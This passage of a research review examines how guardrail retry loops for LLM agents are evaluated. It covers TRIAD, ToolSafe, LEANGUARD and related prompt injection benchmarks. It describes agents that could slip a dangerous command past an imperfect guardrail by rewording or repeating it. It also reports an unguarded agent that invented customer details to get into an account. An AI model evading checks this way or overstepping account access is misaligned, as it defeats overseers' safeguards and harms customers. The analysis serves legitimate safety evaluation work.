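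Two other studies point the same way. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) tested coding agents on repairing software bugs and found that forbidding Claude Code to run any code cost it only 1–3 points, while saving more than half of its tokens. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 improved substantially when it could run more programs in languages it hardly knew. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero however many it could run. Feedback seems to help most when it tells a capable model something it couldn't have worked out alone. (Each extra run in the second study was also another chance to try something, so it doesn't separate the two effects.)

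Extra attempts may also help stronger models less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models generally benefit less from independent attempts and often do better with one long attempt. Retrying without feedback could therefore become an easier baseline to beat, but a study would still need to include that baseline to find out.

### Why safety rejections may be different

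A program that fails its tests doesn't work, but an action that a guardrail rejects might well have completed the task, and the agent may have chosen it for that reason. If the agent doesn't know the rule, it could keep proposing the same action in every fresh attempt, and a message explaining the rule could help far more than feedback did in Verma's experiment. The message might help little if the agent already knows the rule.

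Anchoring could also let an agent get a dangerous command past an imperfect guardrail by slightly rewording it. By contrast, when a model resubmits a faulty program with a trivial change, the tests reject it again and only an attempt is wasted. After a false alarm, though, staying close to the rejected proposal may be right, and feedback that steers the agent elsewhere could make it abandon a good solution.

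Correcting one violation can introduce another. In Yen and colleagues' study, many revised answers addressed every point in the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous answer had met. Over five attempts at reviewing a podcast script against 18 requirements, GPT-5.2 reduced its failures from four to one, but the requirement it still failed was one it had met in the previous attempt.

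The three main experiments also started each retry from a clean state, whereas an agent in the middle of a task may no longer have some safer options available. Sometimes the best response to a rejection is to stop and ask the user, which all three experiments would have counted as a failure.

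## Can a guardrail be credited when only the guarded agent may retry?

Two guardrail studies from June 2026 compared guarded agents that could revise rejected actions with unguarded agents that had no retries. In the test of a framework called TRIAD, the guarded agents completed more than twice as many tasks as the unguarded ones. In the other study, OSGuard, however, the guarded agent safely completed the same number of tasks as the unguarded one.

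### How TRIAD revises a rejected plan

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe TRIAD as a loop between an agent and a guardrail. At each step the agent writes a short plan and requests one tool call. Tri-Guard, a model with 9 billion parameters that the team trained for this job, reads the proposal, the history and the list of tools. It then returns an analysis and one of three decisions:

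- *Proceed*: the tool runs.
- *Update*: the tool doesn't run. The agent receives the analysis and proposes something else, which Tri-Guard checks in turn.
- *Refuse*: the agent must write a refusal, and the run ends.

The limit is three updates per step. In the published pseudocode, the run ends after the third update without checking or executing the agent's last proposal, so at most three proposals per step can reach the tool. Updates don't count toward the limit of five steps per task. A guarded agent can therefore have 15 proposals considered for execution in a run, compared with five for an unguarded agent.

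In practice the difference was much smaller. In one set of runs, Tri-Guard returned an update on 1,885 of 12,075 steps, and 93% of those updates led to a "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision. The agent therefore made about 17% more proposals than there were steps.

The main tests used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which pairs 51 harmless tasks with 40 malicious instructions and simulates all the tools. In direct attacks, the malicious instruction is part of the user's message. In indirect attacks, it is hidden in a tool's response. An attack succeeds if the agent runs the attacker's tool. A task succeeds if the agent completes the user's original request, which normally means running two ordinary tools in the right order. These are the averages over four agents and both kinds of attack:

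| | Attack success | Task success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.45% | 28.45% | 5.3% |
| TRIAD, guardrail without special training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD, Tri-Guard | 10.42% | 68.60% | 20.4% |

The check itself can explain the fall in attack success, because a rejected call doesn't count as a successful attack. In one published transcript, the agent first proposed running the attacker's tool, PayloadTampering. Tri-Guard rejected the call, so the run counts as a failed attack. The rise in task success is harder to explain, because a check alone can only block actions.

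### The same loop with a different guardrail

The middle row of the table shows results for TRIAD with Qwen3.5-9B, the model from which the team trained Tri-Guard. The agents had the same retry limit but completed slightly fewer tasks than with no guardrail. If permission to retry were enough to raise task success, this version should have benefited too.

However, an equal limit didn't mean an equal number of attempts. A "refuse" decision ends the run at once, and the model without special training made that decision far more often. Sun and colleagues report that training shifted Tri-Guard's decisions on contaminated plans from "refuse" towards "update". So Tri-Guard partly learned to give the agent another attempt. This improves the guardrail, but it means the comparison can't isolate the value of the advice.

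We can't tell from the refusal rate how many runs ended this way, because a judge model determines it from the agent's responses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Tri-Guard under indirect attack, 81% of runs completed the task and 39% counted as refusals, so at least a fifth must have done both. In those runs, the agent presumably declined the malicious instruction and finished the user's task. With GPT-5.1 and the guardrail without special training, only 5% counted as refusals, but about 40% of runs ended with no refusal, no successful attack and no completed task. Some of these may have stopped after a "refuse" decision with a partial answer that the judge didn't class as a refusal.

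The team also tried five existing guardrails in the loop, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Under indirect attack, task success ranged from 0.6% to 25%, compared with 62% for Tri-Guard. One of the five, Qwen3Guard, led to few refusals (13%), but 78% of attacks still succeeded because it missed most of them, and a miss doesn't trigger a retry. These guardrails also used a different message, which let the agent choose between refusing and revising.

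Tri-Guard's own refusals lowered agents' scores on harmless tasks. In another benchmark, AgentHarm, the average score on these tasks fell from 86.5% to 75.8%, while refusals rose from 1.6% to 15.6%. The retry loop can recover from a false alarm if the decision is "update", but not if it is "refuse".

### How much could extra draws explain?

Sun and colleagues didn't test an update with an empty message, a version that stopped at the first rejection, or an unguarded agent with extra attempts. The instructions for their published code, Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *TRIAD*, likewise list only an evaluation without a defence and one with the guardrail. (Such controls are feasible. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of another guardrail for tool-using agents, includes a bare denial, with task success of 68.9% against 70.9% with feedback.)

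A rough calculation can still show where blind retries might matter. Suppose an agent gets four independent draws, each following the attack with probability h, the unguarded agent's attack success rate. Suppose also that a perfect checker picks a clean draw whenever there is one. The chance of at least one clean draw is then 1 − h⁴. Four draws is generous, since only three proposals can run. The third column below gives this calculated chance, and the other figures are measured.

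| Agent and attack | Attack success, no guardrail | At least one clean draw in four | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, indirect | 99.5% | 2% | 1.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 92.4% | 27% | 6.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, indirect | 88.7% | 38% | 36.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 87.0% | 43% | 0.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.1, direct | 71.9% | 73% | 36.3% | 72.4% |
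| Kimi-2.5, direct | 68.5% | 78% | 19.2% | 51.1% |
| Kimi-2.5, indirect | 60.2% | 87% | 57.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 27.4% | 99% | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Blind retries can't explain the result in the first row. Even a perfect checker would find a clean draw in only about 2% of cases, yet task success rose by 60 points. In the next three rows, guarded agents also completed more tasks than blind retries would be likely to rescue.

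In the rows from GPT-5.1 under direct attack downwards, blind retries could explain much more of the gain, possibly all of it. They could add the most in the last row, but task success rose by only 2.3 points there, the smallest gain in the table. The average gain of 40 points therefore combines settings where blind retries could explain almost none of the improvement with others where they could explain nearly all of it.

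The calculation makes two simplifications, which cause errors in opposite directions. It assumes that every case is equally risky, which overstates the benefit of extra draws, as explained earlier. It also treats a whole run as one draw, although TRIAD redraws individual steps, and this can understate the benefit. For example, an agent that followed the attack 73% of the time at each of four steps would also have 99.5% attack success over the run, but redrawing each step would rescue more runs than the calculation implies. That probably isn't what happened in the first row, because such an agent would make a clean choice at more than a quarter of its steps and would probably complete more than 1.6% of its tasks.

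TRIAD also raised the average time per step with Qwen3-32B from 1.9 seconds to 7.0. An unguarded agent could have generated each step three times and still finished sooner, though it would have needed some way to choose among the three versions.

### What the update message contains

The message probably explains the largest gains if blind draws can't. A TRIAD update restates the user's task, describes how the agent was misled and, where possible, suggests an alternative. In the PayloadTampering transcript, the user wanted to test an aircraft design in a wind tunnel. Tri-Guard's message suggested the flight simulation or system analysis tool. The agent then used both in turn, and the run counted as a success.

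If the agent has already run tools, the message also lists them and suggests considering a different one. This advice helps on a benchmark where success normally requires two different tools. All the agents had instructions to take at least two steps and not to repeat a tool blindly, but only the guarded ones received this reminder.

A much shorter message might have worked nearly as well. In other researchers' published examples from ASB, the agent has just two ordinary tools and the attacker's. If Sun and colleagues' agents had the same choice of tools, a bare denial of the attacker's tool would leave only the two that the task needs. The calculation above rules out blind resampling as the main cause in some settings, but it doesn't rule out choosing by elimination. An agent in a real office, with dozens of tools and many ways to misuse each, would learn much less from the same denial.

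### What ToolSafe adds

The earlier *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the comparisons that TRIAD lacks. It trained a guardrail called TS-Guard to review every tool call before it runs. After a rejection, the agent sees a safety report that ends "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls." Sun and colleagues contrast this generic hint with TRIAD's specific guidance. In ToolSafe's published transcripts, however, the hint follows an analysis of what the user wanted and how the agent strayed from it, so the difference is smaller than their contrast suggests. TRIAD's main additions are the suggested alternative and the separate instructions for revising and refusing.

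Mou and colleagues compared this loop with a version that used the same guardrail but ended the run at the first rejection. They tested two agents on ASB's direct and indirect attacks and on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. In all six comparisons, the agent that could continue completed more tasks, by 2 to 26 percentage points. Attack success was also slightly higher in all six, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This would be expected if continuing lets agents finish tasks after a rejection but gives the guardrail more chances to miss an attack. However, the version that stopped also had a separate filter for incoming text, which may account for some of the difference.

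Another experiment varied how much the agent learned from a rejection. Some agents received the full analysis and others only the guardrail's risk rating, which is close to a bare denial. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B under indirect attack, along with those for the version that stopped.

| | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 86.50% | 52.25% |
| Stop at first rejection | 6.50% | 50.00% |
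| Continue, risk rating only | 26.04% | 52.45% |
| Continue, full analysis | 7.00% | 58.12% |

When the agent received only the rating, it completed about as many tasks as with no guardrail, and its completion rate was 2.5 points higher than when the run stopped. Adding the rest of the message raised the rate by another 5.7 points. In this test, the explanation seems to have contributed more to task success than the permission to continue.

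Attack success was four times as high when the agent continued with only a rating as when the run stopped. The agent may have kept proposing the attacker's action until the guardrail missed it. In the version that stopped, the guardrail let through about 7.5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (6.5 out of 86.5). If it misses each repeated proposal at the same rate, an agent would need four or five tries to reach 26% attack success. With the full analysis, attack success was almost as low as with stopping, so the explanation may have prevented most of this repetition.

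This result comes from one agent and one kind of attack, but the direction was the same on AgentHarm's harmful requests. The agent refused 95% of them after a full analysis and 80% after a rating alone.

Rejected proposals can also complicate claims about efficiency. In ToolSafe, Mou and colleagues report that the guardrail reduced Qwen2.5-14B's average steps per AgentDojo task from 5.7 to 4.8, with 1.4 rejections per task. If the step count leaves out rejected calls, the guarded agent made about 6.2 proposals per task, more than the unguarded agent's 5.7.

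ToolSafe did much worse in Sun and colleagues' tests than in its original study. Under indirect attack, Kimi-2.5's task success fell from 57.7% without a guardrail to 10.1% with ToolSafe. The two studies used different agents, prompts and scoring rules. ToolSafe also expects the agent to write tool calls as plain text, and Sun and colleagues left out GPT-5.1 because the model didn't do this reliably. We therefore can't attribute TRIAD's lead over ToolSafe to better feedback alone.

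### A retry loop that changed almost nothing

In the OSGuard test described earlier, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan likewise gave retries only to the guarded agent, which could make up to three proposals in each state. These are the outcomes for the 45 tasks, matched one by one:

| | Safe with guardrail | Unsafe with guardrail | Stopped with guardrail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without guardrail | 27 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
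| Unsafe without guardrail | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 2 | 45 |

Safe success showed no net gain, so there was nothing for the retries to inflate.

The guardrail probably objected rarely, because the dangerous steps in these tasks look routine. If so, retries had little chance to help. In one task, the user asks the agent to export a document as a PDF, but a file with the same name already exists and the agent shouldn't overwrite it. In another, the agent has to upload a project's changes without including a file of secret keys in the same folder.

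The guardrail's results on 58 individual actions from runs of these tasks also suggest that most of the 15 runs that stayed unsafe did so because the guardrail missed hazards, not because the agent kept repeating rejected actions. Human annotators had labelled 31 of the actions as allowed and 27 as unsafe or unrelated to the task. The guardrail labelled only 29 of the 58 correctly. Its other published scores imply that 27 to 29 of those correct labels were for allowed actions, so it gave the right label to at most two of the 27 actions it should have blocked. It may have blocked a few more under the wrong label, for example by calling an unsafe action unrelated.

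The retry loop may still have been useful in a way this comparison can't detect. The same scores imply that the guardrail wrongly blocked about three of the 80 allowed actions in the full test set. At that rate, roughly a third of runs with ten harmless actions would include at least one false alarm. If the first rejection had ended the run, several of the 28 safe completions might have been lost. The retry loop could therefore look valuable compared with stopping at the first rejection, even if it looks worthless compared with using no guardrail.

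## Which guardrail experiments separate the check, the retry and the advice?

The tests of TRIAD and OSGuard compared a guarded agent that could revise its actions with an unguarded one that could not, with no version in between. Two other studies from 2026 come closer to separating the check, the retry and the advice because each has a third version. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) varied the rules given to the checker while keeping the retry loop the same. Adding the safety policy to those rules brought no visible gain. *LEANGUARD* used the same checker throughout but varied the message that followed a denial. Adding advice to that message changed how agents behaved, but the rise in completed tasks was small enough to be chance.

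| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues: no checker against a general checker | Planner, check, retries and advice, all at once |
| Sah and colleagues: general checker against one with the policy | The checker's rules, and so both its decisions and its messages |
| *LEANGUARD*: no guardrail against bare denial | The check, the chance to continue and a confirmation screen |
| *LEANGUARD*: bare denial against feedback | The advice |

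### A checker with and without the safety policy

Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes records, and a written policy limits what it may do. A task succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. They ran three versions of the agent on 165 tasks with two models (GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller GLM-4-9B), repeating each run three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

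The two guarded versions are called Triad and Triad-Safety. They are unrelated to the TRIAD framework of Sun and colleagues, which uses a separately trained guardrail. In both versions, one model takes three roles in turn, planning the next step, writing the tool call and checking it. In Triad, the checker applies general standards, such as whether the agent has established the customer's identity. In Triad-Safety, its instructions also contain the policy's safety rules. Both give a reason with each rejection and allow three proposals per turn. The unguarded agent has the same policy document in its instructions but writes its tool calls directly.

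These are the results for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks:

| | All successes | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 20.7% |
| Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |

Each row covers 150 episodes, so the safe successes number one, eight and seven. Adding the policy to the checker therefore reduced safe successes by one, from eight to seven. It also reduced interventions from 81 to 41, which Sah and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary rejections.

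The rise from one safe success to eight is also weak evidence. If all the episodes were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, but three runs of the same task are not independent. This was also the largest gain among the four combinations of model and domain. GPT-OSS-20B's safe success rate never exceeded 0.7%.

Even if the rise is real, the planner could have caused it. Its published instructions make verifying the customer's identity its "TOP PRIORITY" until that is done. The unguarded agent's published airline prompt has no such reminder outside the policy document. The guarded agents received this safety advice before they had proposed anything, and testing the planner without the checker would have shown how much of the gain came from the advice.

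The checker's instructions may explain why the policy added so little. They required it to approve any tool that searches for data, but the most common violation was using invented or unsupported identifiers, which occurred in 68.9% of GLM-4-9B's airline episodes and 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one unguarded run, the customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, got into an account and completed the task. A checker that followed its instructions would have approved that search, so it would have triggered neither a retry nor advice. Sah and colleagues also report that checking intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail, but that figure probably excludes most of the invented identifiers, since nearly all of the model's retail successes still counted as unsafe.

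The benchmark also makes the success rates hard to interpret. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right response to some requests is to refuse and leave the database alone. All six airline success rates in *The Verifier Tax* are below 38%. An agent that does nothing also breaks no rules, so its safe success rate would be 38%, compared with 5.3% for the best agent in that study.

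On this benchmark, then, a checker that ended the run at the first rejection might have raised the score. In one published example of a successful recovery, the customer demanded a refund that the policy ruled out, the checker blocked the cancellation, and the agent refused and passed the customer to a human. Ending the run at the block would have left the database in the same correct state.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the study's main finding as very low because nobody has replicated the exact figures.

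### Acceptance after three rejections

If the checker rejects three proposals in a row, the loop runs the third one anyway so that the episode can continue. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 guarded episodes. When Sah and colleagues counted all 28 as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

The recalculation doesn't show how much harm the forced actions did. Sah and colleagues say that a forced action counts towards unsafe success if it breaks the policy. But an unsafe success must be a completed task, and the agent completed its task in only one of the 28 episodes. The three published rates therefore leave out any violations in the other 27.

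In these 28 episodes, the checker gave the same reason for all three rejections. Sah and colleagues conclude that a limit of five or ten proposals would have made almost no difference. That may be true of their set-up, but it doesn't follow for retry loops in general, because the agents ran at temperature zero. Only the rejection message could then move a model away from its first choice, so its three proposals were not independent samples. With random sampling, some of these agents might have found another action.

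Temperature zero doesn't make a model perfectly repeatable, however. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and then alongside seven copies of the same prompt, and the two outputs differed from the 58th token on. It used vLLM, as did Sah and colleagues. But these occasional differences are a poor substitute for the variation that sampling provides.

In this study, more than 95% of the 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections consisted of a single rejection, so a guarded agent got a little over one extra proposal per episode. These proposals didn't count toward the agent's limit of 15 or 30 turns or toward its number of tool calls.

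The extra attempts do appear in the token counts, which were 2.0 to 2.8 times as high for the guarded agents as for the unguarded ones. This increase is the "verifier tax" of the title, and most of it comes from planning and checking on every turn. A rejection adds about two model calls, one for the new proposal and one to check it. That makes roughly two and a half calls per episode, out of an average of 25 to 31.

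### A denial with and without a reason

*LEANGUARD* used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds customer service for a telecoms company. In each condition, five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks once, for a total of 1,390 episodes. The guardrail is a program of 45 rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It decides without a language model, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same answer.

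With feedback, a denial named the rules that the call broke and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | – | 34 | 48 |

The guardrail with bare denials reduced task success by 3.8 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). When the denials included feedback, the drop was 1.8 points and not significant (p = 0.21). But the difference between the two kinds of denial, which measures the effect of the advice, was not significant either (p = 0.13).

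Feedback had a clearer effect on what agents did next. After 30% of bare denials, the agent's next attempt at the action was the identical call, which the guardrail denied again. With feedback, this happened after 22% of denials. Agents later carried out 9.1% of denied actions properly with feedback, for instance after getting the customer's approval, compared with 5.5% without it (p = 0.02).

Less than half of the fall in blocked calls came from agents repeating denied actions less often. Agents made about 1.6 blocked calls per denied action with bare denials and 1.4 with feedback, which accounts for about 115 of the 264 fewer calls. The rest came from agents attempting fewer different forbidden actions. They may have applied what they learned from one denial to later actions, or the runs may just have gone differently.

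Recoveries also explain only part of the gain in completed tasks. Agents with feedback solved 28 more tasks than agents with bare denials, but the number of solved episodes with a recovery rose by only 10, from 25 to 35.

The guardrail lowered success most in retail, by 8.6 points with bare denials and 7.9 with feedback, so the advice restored very little. One likely reason is a rule that let the agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 158 blocked calls broke it, so some of these denials were false alarms by the benchmark's standard. An agent can get past a random false alarm by proposing the same call again. But this guardrail gives the same result every time, so a retry can get neither a wrongly blocked call nor a forbidden one through, and it helps only if the agent does something different.

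The difference in results between no guardrail and a bare denial also includes the effect of a confirmation screen, which only the guarded agents had. A separate model call simulated this screen for the customer when a change needed the customer's approval.

### Reversals without a denial

The largest model completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%), but the gap is weak evidence that feedback does harm. The model solved 43 tasks only in the bare-denial run and 30 only in the feedback run. In 35 of the 43, the agent in the feedback run never received a denial, so feedback can't have caused those failures. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the simulated customer improvised its replies, so two runs of a task could differ before the guardrail intervened. Among tasks on which at least one run had a denial, the model solved 13 only with bare denials and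 9 only with feedback.

Variation of this size is normal. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. A score from 278 tasks would usually vary more. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared a plain agent with the same agent inside a guardrail whose functions were all switched off. Both averaged 0.36 on 50 airline tasks, but each succeeded on seven tasks that the other failed.

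For the four smaller Qwen models, task success was 2.2 to 5.8 points higher with feedback than with bare denials. Some of the extra successes may also have come from runs in which no denial occurred, but *LEANGUARD* reports runs with and without denials separately only for the model that did worse with feedback.

A second experiment in the same study tested prompt injection in a benchmark called DTap. It allowed less drift between paired runs because both versions of each agent started from the same saved state, with random sampling switched off. The paired runs should have been identical until the guardrail first intervened, and 82.8% were. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guardrail and 5.9% with it. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. The experiment had no bare-denial condition,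 so it did not measure the effect of the advice separately.

### Why zero violations was certain in advance

With the guardrail on, agents in *LEANGUARD* executed no calls that the guardrail's rules forbid. Without it, they executed at least 33, in 28 of the 1,390 episodes. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the zero "holds by construction", because a "formal violation" is a call that the rules deny, and the system runs only calls that they allow. The result confirms that the software worked and that no call went around it, but it can't show that the rules are right or complete, or that the agents became more careful. Even the paper's proofs establish only that the program applies its rules correctly.

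The same appendix compares the zero with results for two other guardrails. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of episodes with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, a guardrail that restricts tools according to the task. Those systems enforced different rules, though, and any deterministic guardrail would score zero against its own rules.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also turns a written policy into fixed rules, but avoids this problem by scoring the system against a separately written version of the policy. In the airline tasks, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The remaining violations show where the enforced rules differ from the reference version. Scoring the system against its own rules would have hidden these differences, because it would have produced zero violations by construction.

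*LEANGUARD* also has a second measure that the guardrail's rules don't determine. A language model read each episode and judged whether any executed call had broken the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guardrail, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. The guardrail therefore seems to have prevented some real violations, but far from all, and the advice didn't reduce them further. The difference between the two kinds of denial could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

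Some of the remaining flags were mistakes by the judge. An audit of the 88 flagged episodes in the feedback condition found 18 in which the agent had switched on roaming for a phone that was abroad, according to the system's records. Other flags involved requirements that the rules didn't cover, such as a limit on the total extra data a customer may buy. In a few episodes, the simulated confirmation screen had recorded an approval incorrectly. The judge was also the largest of the five models under test, so it graded its own work.

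Judges can err in the other direction too. Im had human reviewers confirm 11 episodes in which an agent made a change that the policy forbade, and a judge built on GPT-4.1 mini passed at least ten of them. (How to check a judge is a matter for the section on measurement.)

### What counts as a recovery

Studies of guardrails often report how many agents "recover" after a denial, but they define this so differently that the rates can't be compared.

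Sah and colleagues count an episode as a recovery if it had at least one intervention and ended in task success. They describe recovery as consistently low, from 21% down to nearly zero, and conclude that agents can't find a permitted alternative. But their agents rarely succeeded even without rejections or tool errors. The success rate was 21.3% in episodes with neither and 18.7% in episodes with rejections but no tool errors, so a rejection on its own seems to have made little difference. The lowest figure, no recoveries from safety rejections for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, is based on three cases.

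*LEANGUARD* counts a recovery only if the denied action later runs after the agent has met the missing requirement, so correctly giving up on a forbidden action doesn't count. Of the 1,613 denials based on the policy, 153 were for actions that the policy didn't allow and 191 were for actions that the agent had already completed. Another 534 were for tools on the customer's phone, which the agent was never permitted to use. More than half of the denials could therefore never have led to a recovery, so even a perfect agent would have had a low recovery rate.

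*TACT-Bench* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a blocked episode counts if it still ends in the state that annotators marked as safe. By that definition, 91.7% of blocked episodes counted for one guardrail and 64.6% for another. The first guardrail interrupted 2.6% of harmless episodes and the second 24.7%. This difference in interruptions probably explains much of the gap, because an agent has to find another way to finish the job when a legitimate request is blocked, but may only have to leave things alone when an attack is blocked.

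### A check that only keeps a record

Im's study separates the parts in yet another way. It ran two GPT-4.1 models on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 episodes:

- no checker
- a checker that recorded its objections while every action ran regardless
- a checker that sent its objections to the agent and allowed up to two revisions, after which the last version ran even if the checker still objected
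- the same loop, except that a proposal that still failed was blocked and the episode ended

The second condition is a useful control. Its check only keeps a record, which shouldn't change what the agent does, so any difference from the first condition is noise. The third adds retries and advice together, and the fourth adds the power to block.

None of the three conditions with a checker significantly reduced forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of episodes without a checker. Im traced part of the problem to the summary of evidence that the checker read. It left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checker rejected valid requests. The design could have shown whether retries with advice achieve more than blocking, but neither can help much when the checker lacks the relevant facts.

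### What blind resampling would add

None of these studies included blind resampling. It would be easy to add to *LEANGUARD*, since the models already sample at random. After a denial, the system would delete the denied call from the conversation and ask the model again from the same point.

Comparing these agents with the bare-denial agents, and with others whose run ends at the first denial, would separate the effect of seeing the denial from the value of another draw. Bare denials led to the same call again 30% of the time. If blind draws repeated the call more often than that, even a bare "no" would be giving the models useful information. If they repeated it less often, the models would be anchoring on their own rejected calls, as the small code-writing models did in Verma's experiment. Two or three draws would probably be enough for a first test, because Verma's models made about half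 of their total gain within the first two retries.

An experiment needs placebo or mismatched feedback to show which part of the advice matters, because blind resampling wouldn't reveal this. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one guardrail's explanations with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5.

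*The Verifier Tax* would need a larger change, because its agents would first have to sample at random. The unguarded agent would have to run at the same temperature, because temperature alone can change a score. One coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 20.4% of its tasks at a temperature of zero and 31.4% at 1.0.

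## How should a fair comparison be built?

Retries are part of the product, so they need no discount when a developer makes a claim about the whole product, but they do when the claim is that the checker is accurate or that its advice works.

Even a claim about the whole product should include its cost, since the buyer could spend the money differently. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) compared two ways of helping agents whose tools return faulty data. One adds a short notice to a suspicious result and lists other tools the agent could use. The other, adapted from a published method, has a second model review each tool call before it runs and send it back for revision up to five times. On 80 tasks with each of two models, the notice raised completion by 15 percentage points and cost by 7%. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, which could be due to chance, and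 cost by 498%, so one reviewed run cost as much as almost six runs of the plain agent.

A team should therefore write down its claim first, and then choose a comparison that could prove the claim wrong.

### Choosing what to match

Suppose a guarded agent completes a ten-step task with 12 proposals, and a second model checks each of them. An unguarded agent makes one proposal per step. What it could do with "the same budget" depends on the unit:

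| Unit | Guarded run uses | Unguarded agent could make |
|---|---|---|
| Executed steps | 10 | One run, no extra proposals |
| Proposals | 12 | One run and two spare proposals |
| Model calls, including checks | 24 | Two runs and four spare proposals |

Matching agents on executed steps leaves the extra attempts uncounted. Matching them on proposals works for testing a claim about advice, because every agent gets the same number of chances. The number of model calls is a crude measure of computation, since a one-word verdict counts as much as a long plan.

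Tokens are a better basis for comparison, but a team has to say which tokens it counts. İşcan gave every condition the same budget for generating text, but prompts were longer in the conditions with feedback. In *The Verifier Tax*, guarded agents used at least twice as many tokens as unguarded ones while making only about one extra proposal per episode.

The result of a comparison can also depend on whether resources are measured in money or computing work. Iyengar estimates the resources a sample uses by multiplying the number of output tokens by the model's size raised to a power. The power is 1 for computing work, about 0.7 for typical prices and about 0.5 for waiting time. By this rule, each token from a judge ten times as large as the agent needs ten times as much computing work, costs about five times as much and takes about three times as long.

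Elapsed time differs most from a simple count of attempts. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write several programs for each task in parallel. On one set of short programming tasks, four attempts took 1.35 times as long as one, and eight took 1.73 times as long. To produce a token, the hardware has to move the model's weights from memory to the processor, and one transfer can serve several attempts. Further attempts therefore add little time until the processor has no spare capacity.

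With eight attempts, the 7B model matched a single attempt by a 32B model on one benchmark and beat it on three, while running 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. A comparison that allowed each model one attempt would not have shown this.

How much time compression saves depends on the machine and how busy it is. Four attempts by a heavily compressed model were slower than one attempt by the uncompressed version on an Apple M3 Max, but about 1.6 times faster on an M5 Pro. A server already handling many users has less spare capacity for extra attempts.

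Retries with feedback have to run one after another because the agent can't revise a proposal until the checker has rejected it, whereas blind attempts can all start together. The 7B model could write eight programs in parallel in the time it takes to write two in sequence. Matching the methods on time therefore favours blind resampling, while matching them on the number of proposals favours feedback. Either choice is acceptable, but a study should report which it used.

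### Counting the checker's own cost

When a system with a checker is compared with one that has none, the resources the checker uses should count toward the budget. When two systems use the same checker and differ only in the message after a rejection, each system's checks count toward its own budget, and the difference in resources used for checking is usually small.

Leaving out the computation spent on checking solutions can reverse a result. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing among a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The first took a majority vote on the final answer. The second used a model trained as a verifier to examine each solution up to 32 times, then picked the solution with the best average verdict. With equal numbers of solutions, the verifier looked clearly better, and it matched the vote with a quarter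 as many solutions.

Checking is expensive, however. If the system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, the total cost is proportional to

S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The team allowed checks to be twice as long as solutions, so λ was 2. With 32 checks, each solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

When both methods used the same small amount of computation, voting did better. The verifier needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8%. The same pattern appeared with larger models and a reasoning model, although the break-even point varied. The verifier helped more on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30%.

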